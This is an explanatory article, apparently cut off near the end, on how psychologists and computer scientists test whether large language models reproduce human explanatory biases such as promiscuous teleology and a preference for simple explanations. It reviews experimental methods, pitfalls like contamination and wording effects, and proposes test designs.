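# Human explanatory biases reproduced by large language models

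## Explanatory biases and what counts as reproducing one

An explanatory bias is a systematic preference for one kind of explanation that the evidence does not justify. Psychologists have documented several of these biases in people. In recent years, they and computer scientists have run the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Suppose two friends both cancel the same dinner. They may have quarrelled, or each may have had an ordinary reason, such as a cold or a late meeting. The quarrel makes a better story because it explains both cancellations at once. But if each friend independently cancels one dinner in ten, both will cancel by coincidence about once in 100 dinners (a tenth of a tenth). If a quarrel keeps them both away about once in 400 dinners, coincidence is four times as common, and the probability that a quarrel caused this double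 cancellation is only about 20%. Someone who still chooses the quarrel, and does the same across many similar cases, has an explanatory bias.

An explanation here means an answer to a why-question that names a cause, a process or a purpose. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, they select one or two causes from many, and they find a statistic unsatisfying without a cause to explain it. The most likely explanation is therefore not always the most useful one for a listener. For example, a mechanic who blames a flat battery without describing its chemistry has selected a cause but has not made a mistake. Such tendencies are explanatory preferences.

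A preference counts as a bias only if it departs from a stated norm. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, David Thorstad uses the philosopher Tom Kelly's definition, on which a bias involves "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". The norm is probability theory for the cancelled dinner, and would be accepted geology for the question of why rocks have points. When people disagree about the norm, they disagree about whether there is a bias. The departure must also be systematic, so a respondent who errs at random, sometimes towards the quarrel and sometimes away from it, is unreliable but not biased.

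### How a language model is made

A language model takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to building a die with a huge number of sides, on which more probable words get more sides. The program rolls the die, adds the resulting word to the text, and starts again.

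The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word, or missing words in some designs, throughout a large body of text, and they adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting pretrained model does little except continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests and responses so that it answers as an assistant. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare answers, and developers reward the model for producing the kind the raters prefer.

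Any of these stages could introduce or remove a bias. Text written by people is full of their explanations, and a rater may well reward an answer because it feels satisfying.

Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The simplest way to get it is to add "Let's think step by step" to the end of a request, as Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe in *Machine Psychology*. That sentence alone improves performance on reasoning tasks. Many newer models write out such steps without being asked.

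### Models as participants

Hagendorff and colleagues call the study of models through behavioural experiments "machine psychology". The researcher gives a model the materials of a human experiment, varies one factor, and compares the model's answers with a human baseline, the answers people gave to the same task. Before the experiment, the researcher predicts which pattern of answers should appear if the model has a certain tendency and which should appear if it doesn't.

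In one version of the dinner example, the friends quarrel once in 400 dinners. In a second, otherwise identical version, they quarrel once in 20. A respondent who follows the probabilities should put the chance of a quarrel at about 20% in the first version and above 80% in the second. One who answers "a quarrel" with equal confidence both times is ignoring how often the friends quarrel. A single version could not have shown this, because in the second the satisfying answer is also the right one.

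Researchers can run such experiments on a scale that no psychology laboratory could match. For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight biases, under controlled variations of the prompt. Researchers also have to repeat each question, because the same model can answer it differently each time. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic reasoning tasks, repeating each task ten times per model, and found that some models' answers varied between correct and illogical.

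### Four claims that often run together

"The model reproduces the human bias" can mean any of these:

- The model errs in the same direction as people.
- It errs by the same amount.
- It errs on the same items.
- It errs because it learned the error from people.

Here are some invented scores. Each figure is the probability, in percent, of the more satisfying explanation of a small event.

| Event | Correct answer | People's average | Model's average |
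|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends cancel dinner | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Two lamps fail in one evening | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| A parcel arrives late | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| A houseplant wilts | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Mean | 25 | 40 | 60 |

People overrate the satisfying explanation by 15 points on average, and the model overrates it by 35. People go wrong on the dinner and lamp items but are nearly right on the parcel and plant items, where the model makes its worst errors. A researcher who tested only whether the model's mean was above the correct mean would miss these differences and report a successful replication.

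Much of the published evidence is of that kind. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, and 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, where the influence of one factor depends on another. The models often produced larger effects than people had, and sometimes significant effects where the original study had found none. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) counted a replication when a model's answers passed the same hypothesis tests as the human data. By that standard, a 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model replicated seven of nine laboratory experiments in operations management, while a 7-billion-parameter version failed on six. Such a test checks the direction of an effect, but a model can pass it with an effect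 much larger or smaller than the human one.

Models can also show a weaker bias than people do, or the reverse of it. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports on models prompted to answer as particular people would. In a vaccine scenario that measures omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, while five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. On a test of the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with a poor option because they have already paid for it, all but one of the models showed the reverse of the human pattern.

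The evidence is divided on whether models match people on individual items. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi sorted every answer by whether it was correct and whether it was human-like, and in all seven models most of the wrong answers were not the error that people make. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error more often than the other models, in 21.7% of its responses, but gave other wrong answers in about 44%. Those models date from 2023, but *CogBattery* (2026), which compares newer models with published human data on 13 kinds of task, likewise found that models and people make different errors even when their biases run in the same direction. However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that human and model answers shift together on individual problems about everyday situations, even between prompts that differ by a single word. The tasks are different enough that both results can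 be right. A match on items therefore has to be checked for each bias and can't be assumed from a match in direction.

A model's answers alone cannot establish the fourth claim. A model might share a human error because the error was common in its training text, because raters later rewarded it, or because the task misleads any reasoner with limited information. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence about the model's training.

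### What can spoil the comparison

The materials from the classic experiments, along with the human errors and the correct answers, are all over the internet, so they may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model may repeat either the well-known mistake or the well-known correction. Hagendorff and colleagues consider the reuse of the original wording a significant shortcoming of many studies in the field. Several studies found that human-like biases had largely disappeared in newer models, and Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that either better reasoning or leaked test items could explain this. They recommend keeping the structure of a task and changing its wording, characters and order. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this for the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging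 two events together more probable than one of them alone, using 20 newly written character sketches and 15 pairs of events in place of the textbook cases.

Wording can drive a result even when the items are new. Schröder and colleagues took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning substantially. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The correlation between human and model ratings was between .97 and .99 on the original scenarios for all four models in the study, but fell to between .46 and .64 on the reworded ones. One of the four was Centaur, a version of Llama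 with extra training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments, and it did no better than plain Llama. The study measured moral ratings, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, so the size of the drop may not carry over to explanations or to current systems. Even so, near-perfect agreement on familiar items does not rule out poor agreement on items that look almost the same.

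People and models can also use the answer scale differently. For the execution of surrendering troops, people averaged −2.49 with a wide spread, while GPT-4o-mini gave −4 all ten times. This difference does not affect a correlation, because stretching every rating towards the ends of the scale keeps the items in the same order. But it does affect a comparison of raw amounts, where it can make a habit of using extreme numbers look like a stronger bias. The spreads are not comparable either, because the human spread reflects differences between people, while the model's reflects variation across ten samples from one model.

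One way round the problem is a measure without units. For anchoring, the pull that a number seen beforehand exerts on a later estimate, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses

index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor),

where the high estimate is the one given after the high anchor. If anchors of 10 and 1,000 lead to estimates of 50 and 500, the index is ln 10 / ln 100, or 0.5. Zero means that the anchor had no influence, and 1 that the estimate moved in full proportion to it. The study computes the index separately for irrelevant and for informative anchors, which is sensible, since moving towards an informative number need not be an error at all.

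A poor score can also mislead. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that many psychological tasks rely on assumptions and cultural context that do not fully apply to machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) argues that incidental features of a test can hide a model's ability. A multiple-choice format, for instance, may prompt a short answer from a model that would have reasoned correctly in a longer one.

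### Thorstad's defence of the models

Thorstad's objection concerns the norm used to identify biases. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he counts something as a bias in a model if it would be a bias in a person, and argues that several alleged biases in models would not be biases in a person. Philosophers and psychologists have long defended human reasoning by showing that a supposed error is a reasonable response to the information available. Thorstad holds that the same defences work at least as well for models.

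One of his cases concerns medical text. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 on passages about pairs of drugs, each labeled with one of four types of interaction or as "negative", meaning no interaction. The "negative" label applied to 85.2% of the examples. Lin and Ng then replaced all the medical terms in test sentences with "N/A" and asked the model to classify what was left. They reasoned that an unbiased model should choose each of the five labels 20% of the time, since the sentences no longer gave it anything to go on. After training on the full set of 25,296 examples, the model chose "negative" about 72% of the time, 52 percentage points above that figure. Lin and Ng called this availability bias, the tendency to judge things common because examples come easily to mind.

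Thorstad replies that the model had learned that most pairs of drugs in the collection do not interact, and that a good Bayesian reasoner relies on such prior knowledge when a sentence carries no information. By this standard, 72% is too low rather than too high. The uniform norm is also arbitrary, because merging the four interaction labels into one would raise the "unbiased" rate for "negative" from 20% to 50% even though nothing about the drugs had changed.

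This seems right as a criticism of the norm, but a defensible answer can still come from an unsound process. It is less convincing as an account of the model, because Thorstad holds that the tendency grows with the amount of training data, whereas the excess rose from 26.3 points after 10 examples to 77.7 after 100 and then fell to 39.7 after 1,000.

Thorstad also draws support from an observation by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues that when two very different kinds of reasoner make the same apparent error, the more likely explanation is that the problem itself leads any sensible reasoner to it. This inference would be strong if the two were independent, but a model that has learned from human writing is not independent of people. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

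For explanatory biases, the defence is strongest when an experiment does not state the background probabilities. A respondent who prefers the simpler of two explanations may then have good reason to think that simpler explanations are usually true. The defence is much weaker when the experimenter states the probabilities, as in the dinner example.

Thorstad lists base-rate neglect and confirmation bias among the alleged biases that still need assessment. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) accepts one bias, the framing effect, as both real and undesirable. Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller tested for it with a disease likely to kill 600 people and two programmes against it, described either by how many people each would save or by how many would die. Language models, like people, favoured different programmes depending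 on the description. The programmes are the same in both versions, so prior knowledge gives no reason to change the choice.

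## Explaining things by their purpose

A teleological explanation explains a thing by the purpose or function it serves, as in "kangaroos have long tails for balance". A mechanistic explanation explains it by the process that produced it, such as how the tail grows. A thing can have both kinds of explanation.

Purpose is often a good explanation. If someone makes a pen so that people can write with it, the pen exists for writing. Likewise, a woman may cross the road to get to the other side. Natural selection can also make a purpose explanatory, even though nobody intends anything in evolution. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, give the example of the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar that pulls grubs out of logs with its very thin middle finger. Ancestors with thin fingers got more grubs and left more offspring, so pulling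 out grubs is part of why aye-ayes have thin middle fingers today.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a rule that covers all of these cases. A teleological explanation is warranted if, and only if, the function it cites helped to bring about the thing it explains. "People have noses to hold up glasses" is unwarranted because noses, though good at holding up glasses, did not evolve to do so. Knowing what kind of thing is being explained isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is warranted. A purpose is the right sort of explanation for an aye-aye's finger, but the Sakalava legend that the animal uses it to cut a vein in sleeping humans is false. An experimenter therefore has to check the facts behind each item.

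### Three hard cases

The explanation "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is unwarranted because oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis, which was releasing it long before animals existed. A useful check for such explanations is whether the thing being explained would still exist without those who benefit from it.

"Mosses form around rocks to stop soil erosion" fails the same check on its ordinary reading. Mosses can hold soil in place, but they grow on rocks because their spores land there and have enough moisture to grow. If gripping the soil kept a moss's own patch from washing away and so helped it leave more descendants, "mosses grip the ground to keep soil in place" could be warranted. The original statement would still be wrong about why mosses form around rocks.

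"Finches diversified in order to survive" is the most awkward item because survival was one of the causes. Birds whose beaks suited the local food survived more often, and over many generations the populations diverged. But no finch was trying to diversify, and selection acted on the survival of individual birds rather than on a need of finches in general. A strict reader will call the statement false, but a biologist might accept it as loose shorthand for natural selection, so accepting it is weak evidence of a bias.

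### Purposes in children and hurried adults

The psychologist Deborah Kelemen argues that people are prone to "promiscuous teleology", attributing purposes to all kinds of things. In one of her experiments, preschool children and adults said what various things were "for". They were explicitly allowed to answer that a thing was not for anything. The adults mostly attributed purposes only to artefacts and parts of living things, while the four- and five-year-olds found a purpose for almost everything, including mountains ("for climbing") and clouds ("for raining").

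Kelemen then checked whether the children were merely listing what things can do. The children heard two characters disagree about tigers, for example. One thought that tigers exist for a purpose, such as walking or living in a zoo, and the other thought that tigers just happen to do these things. The children again tended to choose the purpose. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) point out in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* that the two options were not equivalent, because only one was an explanation.

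Later experiments had participants choose between a purpose and a physical explanation. Rocks might be pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them, or because bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. Younger schoolchildren in the United States chose purposes for rocks as well as for animals, whereas adults chose them only for biological features. The children did so even after Kelemen had described to them the physical process that forms clouds.

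Education reduces the tendency. De Smedt and De Cruz describe a study of Romani adults in Romania, in which those with more years of schooling accepted fewer purposes for things like sand. Holders of doctorates, whether in the sciences or the humanities, accepted fewer than other adults. People with Alzheimer's disease accepted more than other older adults, perhaps because they had lost access to the mechanistic explanations they once knew. In *The Natural Design Default*, Kelemen says that people are strongly predisposed to construct beliefs about purpose, but that physical, social and cultural environments bring these beliefs out. She does not conclude that the tendency is innate.

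If adults keep the tendency and merely suppress it, hurrying them should bring it back. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested this in 2009. Undergraduates judged explanations as good or bad, either at their own pace or under one of two time limits, the shorter being 3.2 seconds. The hurried students accepted significantly more unwarranted purpose-based explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", but did not make more errors on control items such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". Kelemen and colleagues later found the same pattern in professional physical scientists. Accuracy differed between the hurried and unhurried groups by 14 percentage points on unwarranted purpose-based explanations, but by only 3 points on control items. In a Chinese sample, the differences were 14 and 6 points.

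*Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022) raises two serious problems with this method. One is that researchers drop participants who answer too few items in time. In an earlier experiment with 138 people, the hurried group shrank from roughly 83 to 34, while the unhurried group went from roughly 55 to 54. The hurried participants who remain may be unusually quick or unreflective.

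The other problem is that time pressure might simply make people say yes more often. Saying yes produces errors on false control items but correct answers on true ones, so averaging over both can hide the effect. A fair comparison would use only false controls, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". These criticisms weaken the claim that adults are suppressing a default, but they matter much less for the experiments on children, which did not depend on time pressure.

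### Why some false purposes are convincing

People quickly reject "animals grow fur because they need to smell things", though it has the same form as explanations they accept. Liquin and Lombrozo think the difference is structure-function fit, or how well a thing's structure suits the proposed function. Fur is plainly no use for smelling. It takes more thought to reject the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, because oxygen is exactly what breathing animals need.

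Fit is usually a sensible cue, because form rarely matches function closely by accident. Wings are aerodynamic because natural selection favoured aerodynamic wings. But the cue can mislead when the benefit is a side effect. Earthworm tunnels are very good at aerating soil, yet earthworms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun. People can overrule the cue if they know this and stop to think. Otherwise, they may accept the wrong explanation, that earthworms tunnel in order to aerate soil.

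In five studies with 852 participants, Liquin and Lombrozo found that information about function made people rely less on mechanisms when judging an explanation, and that fit was the best candidate for what they relied on instead. In the fifth study, people accepted unwarranted purposes more often when fit was high, with or without time pressure. The effect of fit also extended beyond biology.

This account suggests one way a language model could acquire the same error. Judging fit requires no knowledge of how a thing came about. "Oxygen" and "breathe" often occur together in writing, and a model could learn that they belong together without learning which explains which. If this conjecture is right, models should accept false purposes with good fit more often than false purposes with poor fit.

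### The relational objection

Someone who agrees that clouds are for raining may not believe that anyone designed them for it. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin raise this objection and suggest that such answers express relations between living things and their surroundings. From the point of view of an animal that needs rain, the cloud has a purpose, and "for" may describe that relation rather than the cloud's origin.

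One example is the question of whether pine trees grow in the mountains of California because they are homes for birds. A respondent trained in Western science may say no, because trees grow from seeds. Another may say yes, because birds nest in the pines, eat harmful insects and spread the seeds. The second answer is good ecology and has some causal support, since pines grow poorly in places birds have abandoned.

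The relational reading would also resolve two puzzles. Infants already distinguish living things from artefacts, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. And Indigenous people without much Western schooling often know more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults, yet they tend to accept more of the supposedly mistaken purposes. Whether or not people believe in a designer, ojalehto and colleagues predict that they should accept several purposes for one natural thing and see those purposes as depending on a point of view.

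Some evidence favours Kelemen's reading instead. Liquin and Lombrozo cite studies linking acceptance of unwarranted purposes to beliefs about intelligent design or Mother Nature, as one would expect if people were thinking of an agent. The wording of the question also matters. "What are clouds for?" easily allows a relational answer, but "the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them" is harder to read as anything but a claim about why the rocks are pointy. An experiment can separate the two readings by also asking, for example, whether trees would still produce oxygen if animals had never existed. Someone who accepts the purpose but answers yes has probably expressed a relation. Without that further question, an answer of "true" is ambiguous, whether it comes from a child or a model.

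### What a thing is for and what it is

Most of the evidence about models and purposes concerns how models categorise things. Musker and Pavlick (2023) examined how GPT-3 and GPT-4 represent words such as "mop", "pencil" and "whistle", using human test materials about the form, use and history of objects. These objects are all artefacts, which do have purposes, so the materials were not suited to testing whether models see purposes where there are none.

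Zhang, She and colleagues included natural things in *You are what you're for*, a study of essentialism, the belief that things have underlying properties that make them what they are. They first gave GPT-3 and BLOOM, a large open multilingual model, the materials from several human experiments, querying each model 50 times per condition. GPT-3 gave the human majority's answer 63% to 75% of the time in experiments that mentioned what a thing was for, but as little as 7% of the time in some that did not.

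They then wrote new stories about transformations. In one, scientists perform a procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards the animal looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. Is it a chicken or a worm? The researchers used four living things, four artefacts and four non-living natural things (lightning, cloud, sun and soil), and varied appearance and purpose independently.

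- **Purpose against appearance.** A change of purpose raised the probability that GPT-3 would call the thing by its new name by about 80 percentage points. A change of appearance raised it by 11.
- **Material against appearance.** When the stories described what the thing consisted of instead of what it was for, a change of material had an effect of 46 points and a change of appearance 26.
- **All three together.** Purpose had a larger effect than material, and material had a larger effect than appearance. The lead of purpose over material was 74 points for artefacts and 59 for living things, but only 7 for non-living natural things.

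BLOOM showed much weaker effects, and many of its answers were too unclear to classify. The three new experiments compared conditions within each model and had no new human baseline.

The results show that GPT-3 was sensitive to purpose, but not that it accepted false purposes. The stories stated what the thing did after the procedure, and the model only had to choose a name for it, not judge whether chickens exist in order to produce eggs. A reasoner with no belief in natural purposes could give the same answers, because something that breaks down organic matter and lays no eggs is behaving more like a worm than a chicken. Zhang and colleagues reply that transformation stories are the classic test of belief in essences, and that the model was tracking more than a useful clue. Even if they are right, the results would be evidence of a belief about what makes something a chicken, not about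 why chickens exist.

The preparation of the materials came closer to a test. The researchers asked GPT-3 questions such as "What is the purpose of a chicken?" ten times per item and used its most common answer in the stories. But the question presupposes a purpose, whereas Kelemen had told her participants that they could say there was none. The extra weight GPT-3 gave to purpose was also small, and at its lowest, for lightning, clouds, sun and soil. Children, unlike adults, readily supply purposes for such things, so a promiscuous reasoner would be most conspicuous there.

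### Purposes in answers to "why" questions

The explanations that models write freely also show their preferences. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, collected 13,392 "why" questions that GPT-4 generated and people helped filter. They had four models answer each question for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education, and once with no reader specified. They then measured how much of the reasoning was mechanistic and how much was functional, meaning that it gave a purpose. The figures below are the percentages of mechanistic reasoning.

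| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No reader specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55 | 57 | 64 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 55 | 58 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 53 | 57 | 64 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama (8B) | 57 | 56 | 58 | 57 |

The share of mechanistic reasoning rose steadily with the reader's education in three of the models but barely changed in the DeepSeek model. Joshi and colleagues connect the pattern with children's preference for explanations based on purpose. The models may have learned that writing for children contains more of these explanations, or a purpose may be easier to put in plain words than a mechanism.

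When no reader was specified, every model gave purposes somewhat more often than the answers Google displayed above its search results, which were 65% mechanistic. Calling this difference a bias would be a mistake, because many of the questions, such as "Why do countries have flags?", warrant an answer that gives a purpose. Even for natural processes, both kinds of answer can be correct. Plants shed pollen because the tips of their anthers dry out, and shedding pollen also serves reproduction. The percentages do not separate warranted purposes from unwarranted ones, which is the distinction needed to identify a bias.

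### A direct test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a language model on Kelemen's items or on new items of the same design. Whether models accept unwarranted purposes as people do is therefore an open question.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. It would need new items, to avoid contamination. Each phenomenon should appear in several versions, as in these invented examples:

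| Type of item | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purpose, good fit | Rock pools hold water so that crabs can survive low tide | False |
| Unwarranted purpose, poor fit | Rock pools hold water so that gulls can sharpen their beaks | False |
| False mechanism | Rock pools hold water because seaweed melts in the sun | False |
| True mechanism | Rock pools hold water because the tide fills hollows in the rock | True |
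| Warranted purpose | Crabs have claws in order to grasp food | True |

The false mechanisms are the most important control. A simple measure of the bias would be

bias = share of unwarranted purposes accepted − share of false mechanisms accepted.

A model that accepted 30% of the unwarranted purposes and 10% of the false mechanisms would have a bias of 20 percentage points. One that accepted 30% of both would agree too readily but have no bias toward purposes. The warranted purposes would show whether a model has instead learned to reject any statement containing "so that". Comparing items with good and poor fit would test the structure-function account. People should answer the same items, since a human baseline from old items would not be comparable.

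To find out where a bias came from, researchers should run the test on both the pretrained and tuned versions of the same model. The pretrained version may not answer questions reliably, so they should compare the probabilities that each version assigns to "true" and "false" as the next word. If the pretrained version shows the bias, tuning did not introduce it.

They should also compare the tuned model's immediate one-word answers with its answers after chain-of-thought. This would be roughly like putting people under time pressure, though a hurried person has less time to think than usual, while a model uses about as much computation for an immediate "true" as for any other word. If written reasoning made the model accept fewer unwarranted purposes but not fewer false mechanisms, the pattern would closely resemble Kelemen and Rosset's result.

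A current model may well identify all the false statements, because it has learned how rock pools and photosynthesis work. It could still give unwarranted purposes when answering an open question, especially when writing for a child. The experiment should therefore include open questions such as "Why do rock pools hold water?", keep the audience fixed, and have raters count only purposes that played no part in producing the thing.

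## Preferring simple and coherent stories

Ruling out a false purpose usually leaves several possible causes, and the evidence may fit more than one of them. People then tend to favour a simple explanation, or one whose parts fit together. Both tendencies are often sensible, but either can lead people away from the most probable explanation, and the two sometimes favour different explanations.

### Two qualities that can conflict

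Isaac Newton advised scientists to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what they observe. On this view, a simpler explanation is one with fewer causes. Psychologists also use a different count, which includes only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained.

| Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe burst | 1 | 1 |
| A frost burst a pipe | 2 | 1 |
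| A drain blocked and the roof leaked | 2 | 2 |

The frost explains the burst pipe, so the simplicity of the frost account depends on which causes are counted. It is no simpler than the drain-and-roof account if every cause counts, but as simple as the burst pipe alone if only unexplained causes count. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, count every cause, whereas *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* counts only unexplained ones. Two studies of simplicity may therefore measure different things.

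Simplicity can also be measured by the length of an explanation. Counting everyday words works poorly, since "a curse" is shorter than any of the three accounts above. Mathematicians instead use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists it among several formal definitions of simplicity. Such definitions are precise but hard to apply to an ordinary explanation of a damp wall.

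Coherence is how well the parts of an account support one another. "A frost burst a pipe" is more coherent than "a pipe burst" because the frost makes the burst pipe unsurprising. But it also adds a cause, which makes it less probable. If there is a 10% chance that a pipe burst, and a 60% chance that frost was the cause if one did, the frost account has a 6% chance of being true.

It is hard to test whether people value simplicity for its own sake, because a simpler explanation can also be more probable. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants rated pregnancy as a better and more probable explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a stomach virus. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that the participants may have been judging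 probability alone. If the four conditions are about equally common, the three together cannot be more probable than pregnancy. An experimenter has to make the complex explanation the more probable one and see whether people still reject it.

### One disease or two

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A single disease with a probability of 0.001 would cause both. Alternatively, the patient might have two other diseases, each of which causes one symptom and has a probability of 0.05. If these two diseases are independent, the probability of having both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. If nothing else causes the symptoms, the chance that the patient has the pair is about 71%.

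The simpler explanation would be the right choice if all three diseases were equally common. If each had a probability of 0.05, the single disease would be 20 times as likely as the pair. A doctor who knew nothing about how common the diseases were would have good reason to suspect the single disease first.

Lombrozo gave students problems of this kind about aliens, so that medical knowledge could not influence the answers. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes purple spots. When Lombrozo did not say how common the diseases were, 96% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. Of these, 39% said it was more likely. Another 39% said one disease was sufficient, which is close to the separate preference for single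 sufficient causes.

Another 144 students learned how many of the 750 aliens on the planet had each disease. Each student saw only one set of numbers. The table shows five of the eight conditions, with 18 students in each. The middle column gives the percentage who would have chosen the single disease if the group's choices had matched the probabilities.

| Probability of single disease : pair | Matching the probabilities | Students' choices |
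|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 89% |
| 2 : 3 | 40% | 61% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 39% |

The students did respond to the numbers, but they started with a strong preference for the single disease. Lombrozo's analysis amounts to

odds of choosing the single disease = k × (probability of single disease / probability of pair),

where k is 1 for a group whose choices match the probabilities. For the students, k was about 4, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6. The pair therefore had to be about four times as likely as the single disease before half of them would choose it. For the human patient above, where the pair is 2.5 times as likely, the formula predicts that about 62% would choose the single disease, compared with 29% if choices matched the probabilities.

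The value of k depends on treating the share of students who chose an explanation as a degree of belief. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would never choose the single disease in the last four rows, so by that stricter norm every such choice was an error.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the result. On a separate problem, 69% of the students correctly calculated the probability of two things happening together, and these students were not significantly more likely to choose the pair of diseases. Doing the calculation for participants did make a difference. In a further experiment at the 2 : 3 ratio, Lombrozo told participants that 50 aliens had the syndrome and about 73 had both of the other diseases, and only 17% chose the syndrome. Among participants who were not given the figure of 73 but were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying"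 one, 46% chose the syndrome. This was not significantly different from the original 61%, though the groups were small.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory of the evidence. In one version, participants saw pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, participants who had chosen the pair estimated 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. They did not overestimate how common the other diseases were, and participants did not overestimate the single disease when it was a reasonable choice. Lombrozo therefore thinks the choice caused the overestimate rather than the reverse.

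These experiments show a bias toward simple explanations, because the students had the probabilities they needed and still didn't follow them. But the bias is strongest when people have to combine the probabilities themselves. A model that can easily multiply 0.05 by 0.05 might not need to use simplicity as a substitute for the calculation.

### When people want more causes

Lombrozo's diseases always produced their symptoms. Most real causes do not, and this can favour a complex explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation given the evidence is proportional to

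P(explanation) × P(evidence if the explanation is true).

Suppose a single disease has a probability of 0.01 and produces both symptoms in 10% of patients, while a pair of diseases has a probability of 0.0025 and produces them in 80%. Multiplying each probability by its symptom rate gives 0.001 for the single disease and 0.002 for the pair, so the pair is the better explanation even though it is only a quarter as common.

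Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people use a rough version of this rule, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. According to Blom and colleagues' summary, participants preferred complex explanations when causes produced their effects only some of the time, and favoured simplicity more for physical systems than for social ones.

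Preferences also change when people judge explanations of real things. Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from websites including Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users ask for plain answers. People rated explanations higher when they were longer and involved more causal mechanisms. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. But people also gave higher ratings when the writer seemed to be an expert, and experts may well write longer answers, so the ratings don't establish that people like extra causes in themselves.

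Experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a bias towards complexity. Their participants preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. Lim and Oppenheimer also found a general preference for complexity, which was stronger when the event being explained was complex.

The preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when one cause competed with two causes to explain two independent effects, as in the disease problems. It was modest when the two causes were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure.

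Blom and colleagues asked 123 people and five industry experts to rate explanations produced by an automated reasoning system, such as why it had concluded that a ship was fishing illegally. People did not want every logical step, but they were less satisfied when the simplification removed information that connected the causes. This suggests that coherence mattered more to them than the number of causes.

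A model that prefers long explanations may therefore resemble the readers of Explain Like I'm Five, and one that prefers to explain symptoms with a single disease may resemble the students Lombrozo studied, but neither preference holds for humans in general.

### Can models find the simplest hypothesis?

No published study appears to have given Lombrozo's disease problems to language models. In the closest test, models invent explanations instead of choosing between them. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built small fictional worlds, hid some of the facts, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a list of observations.

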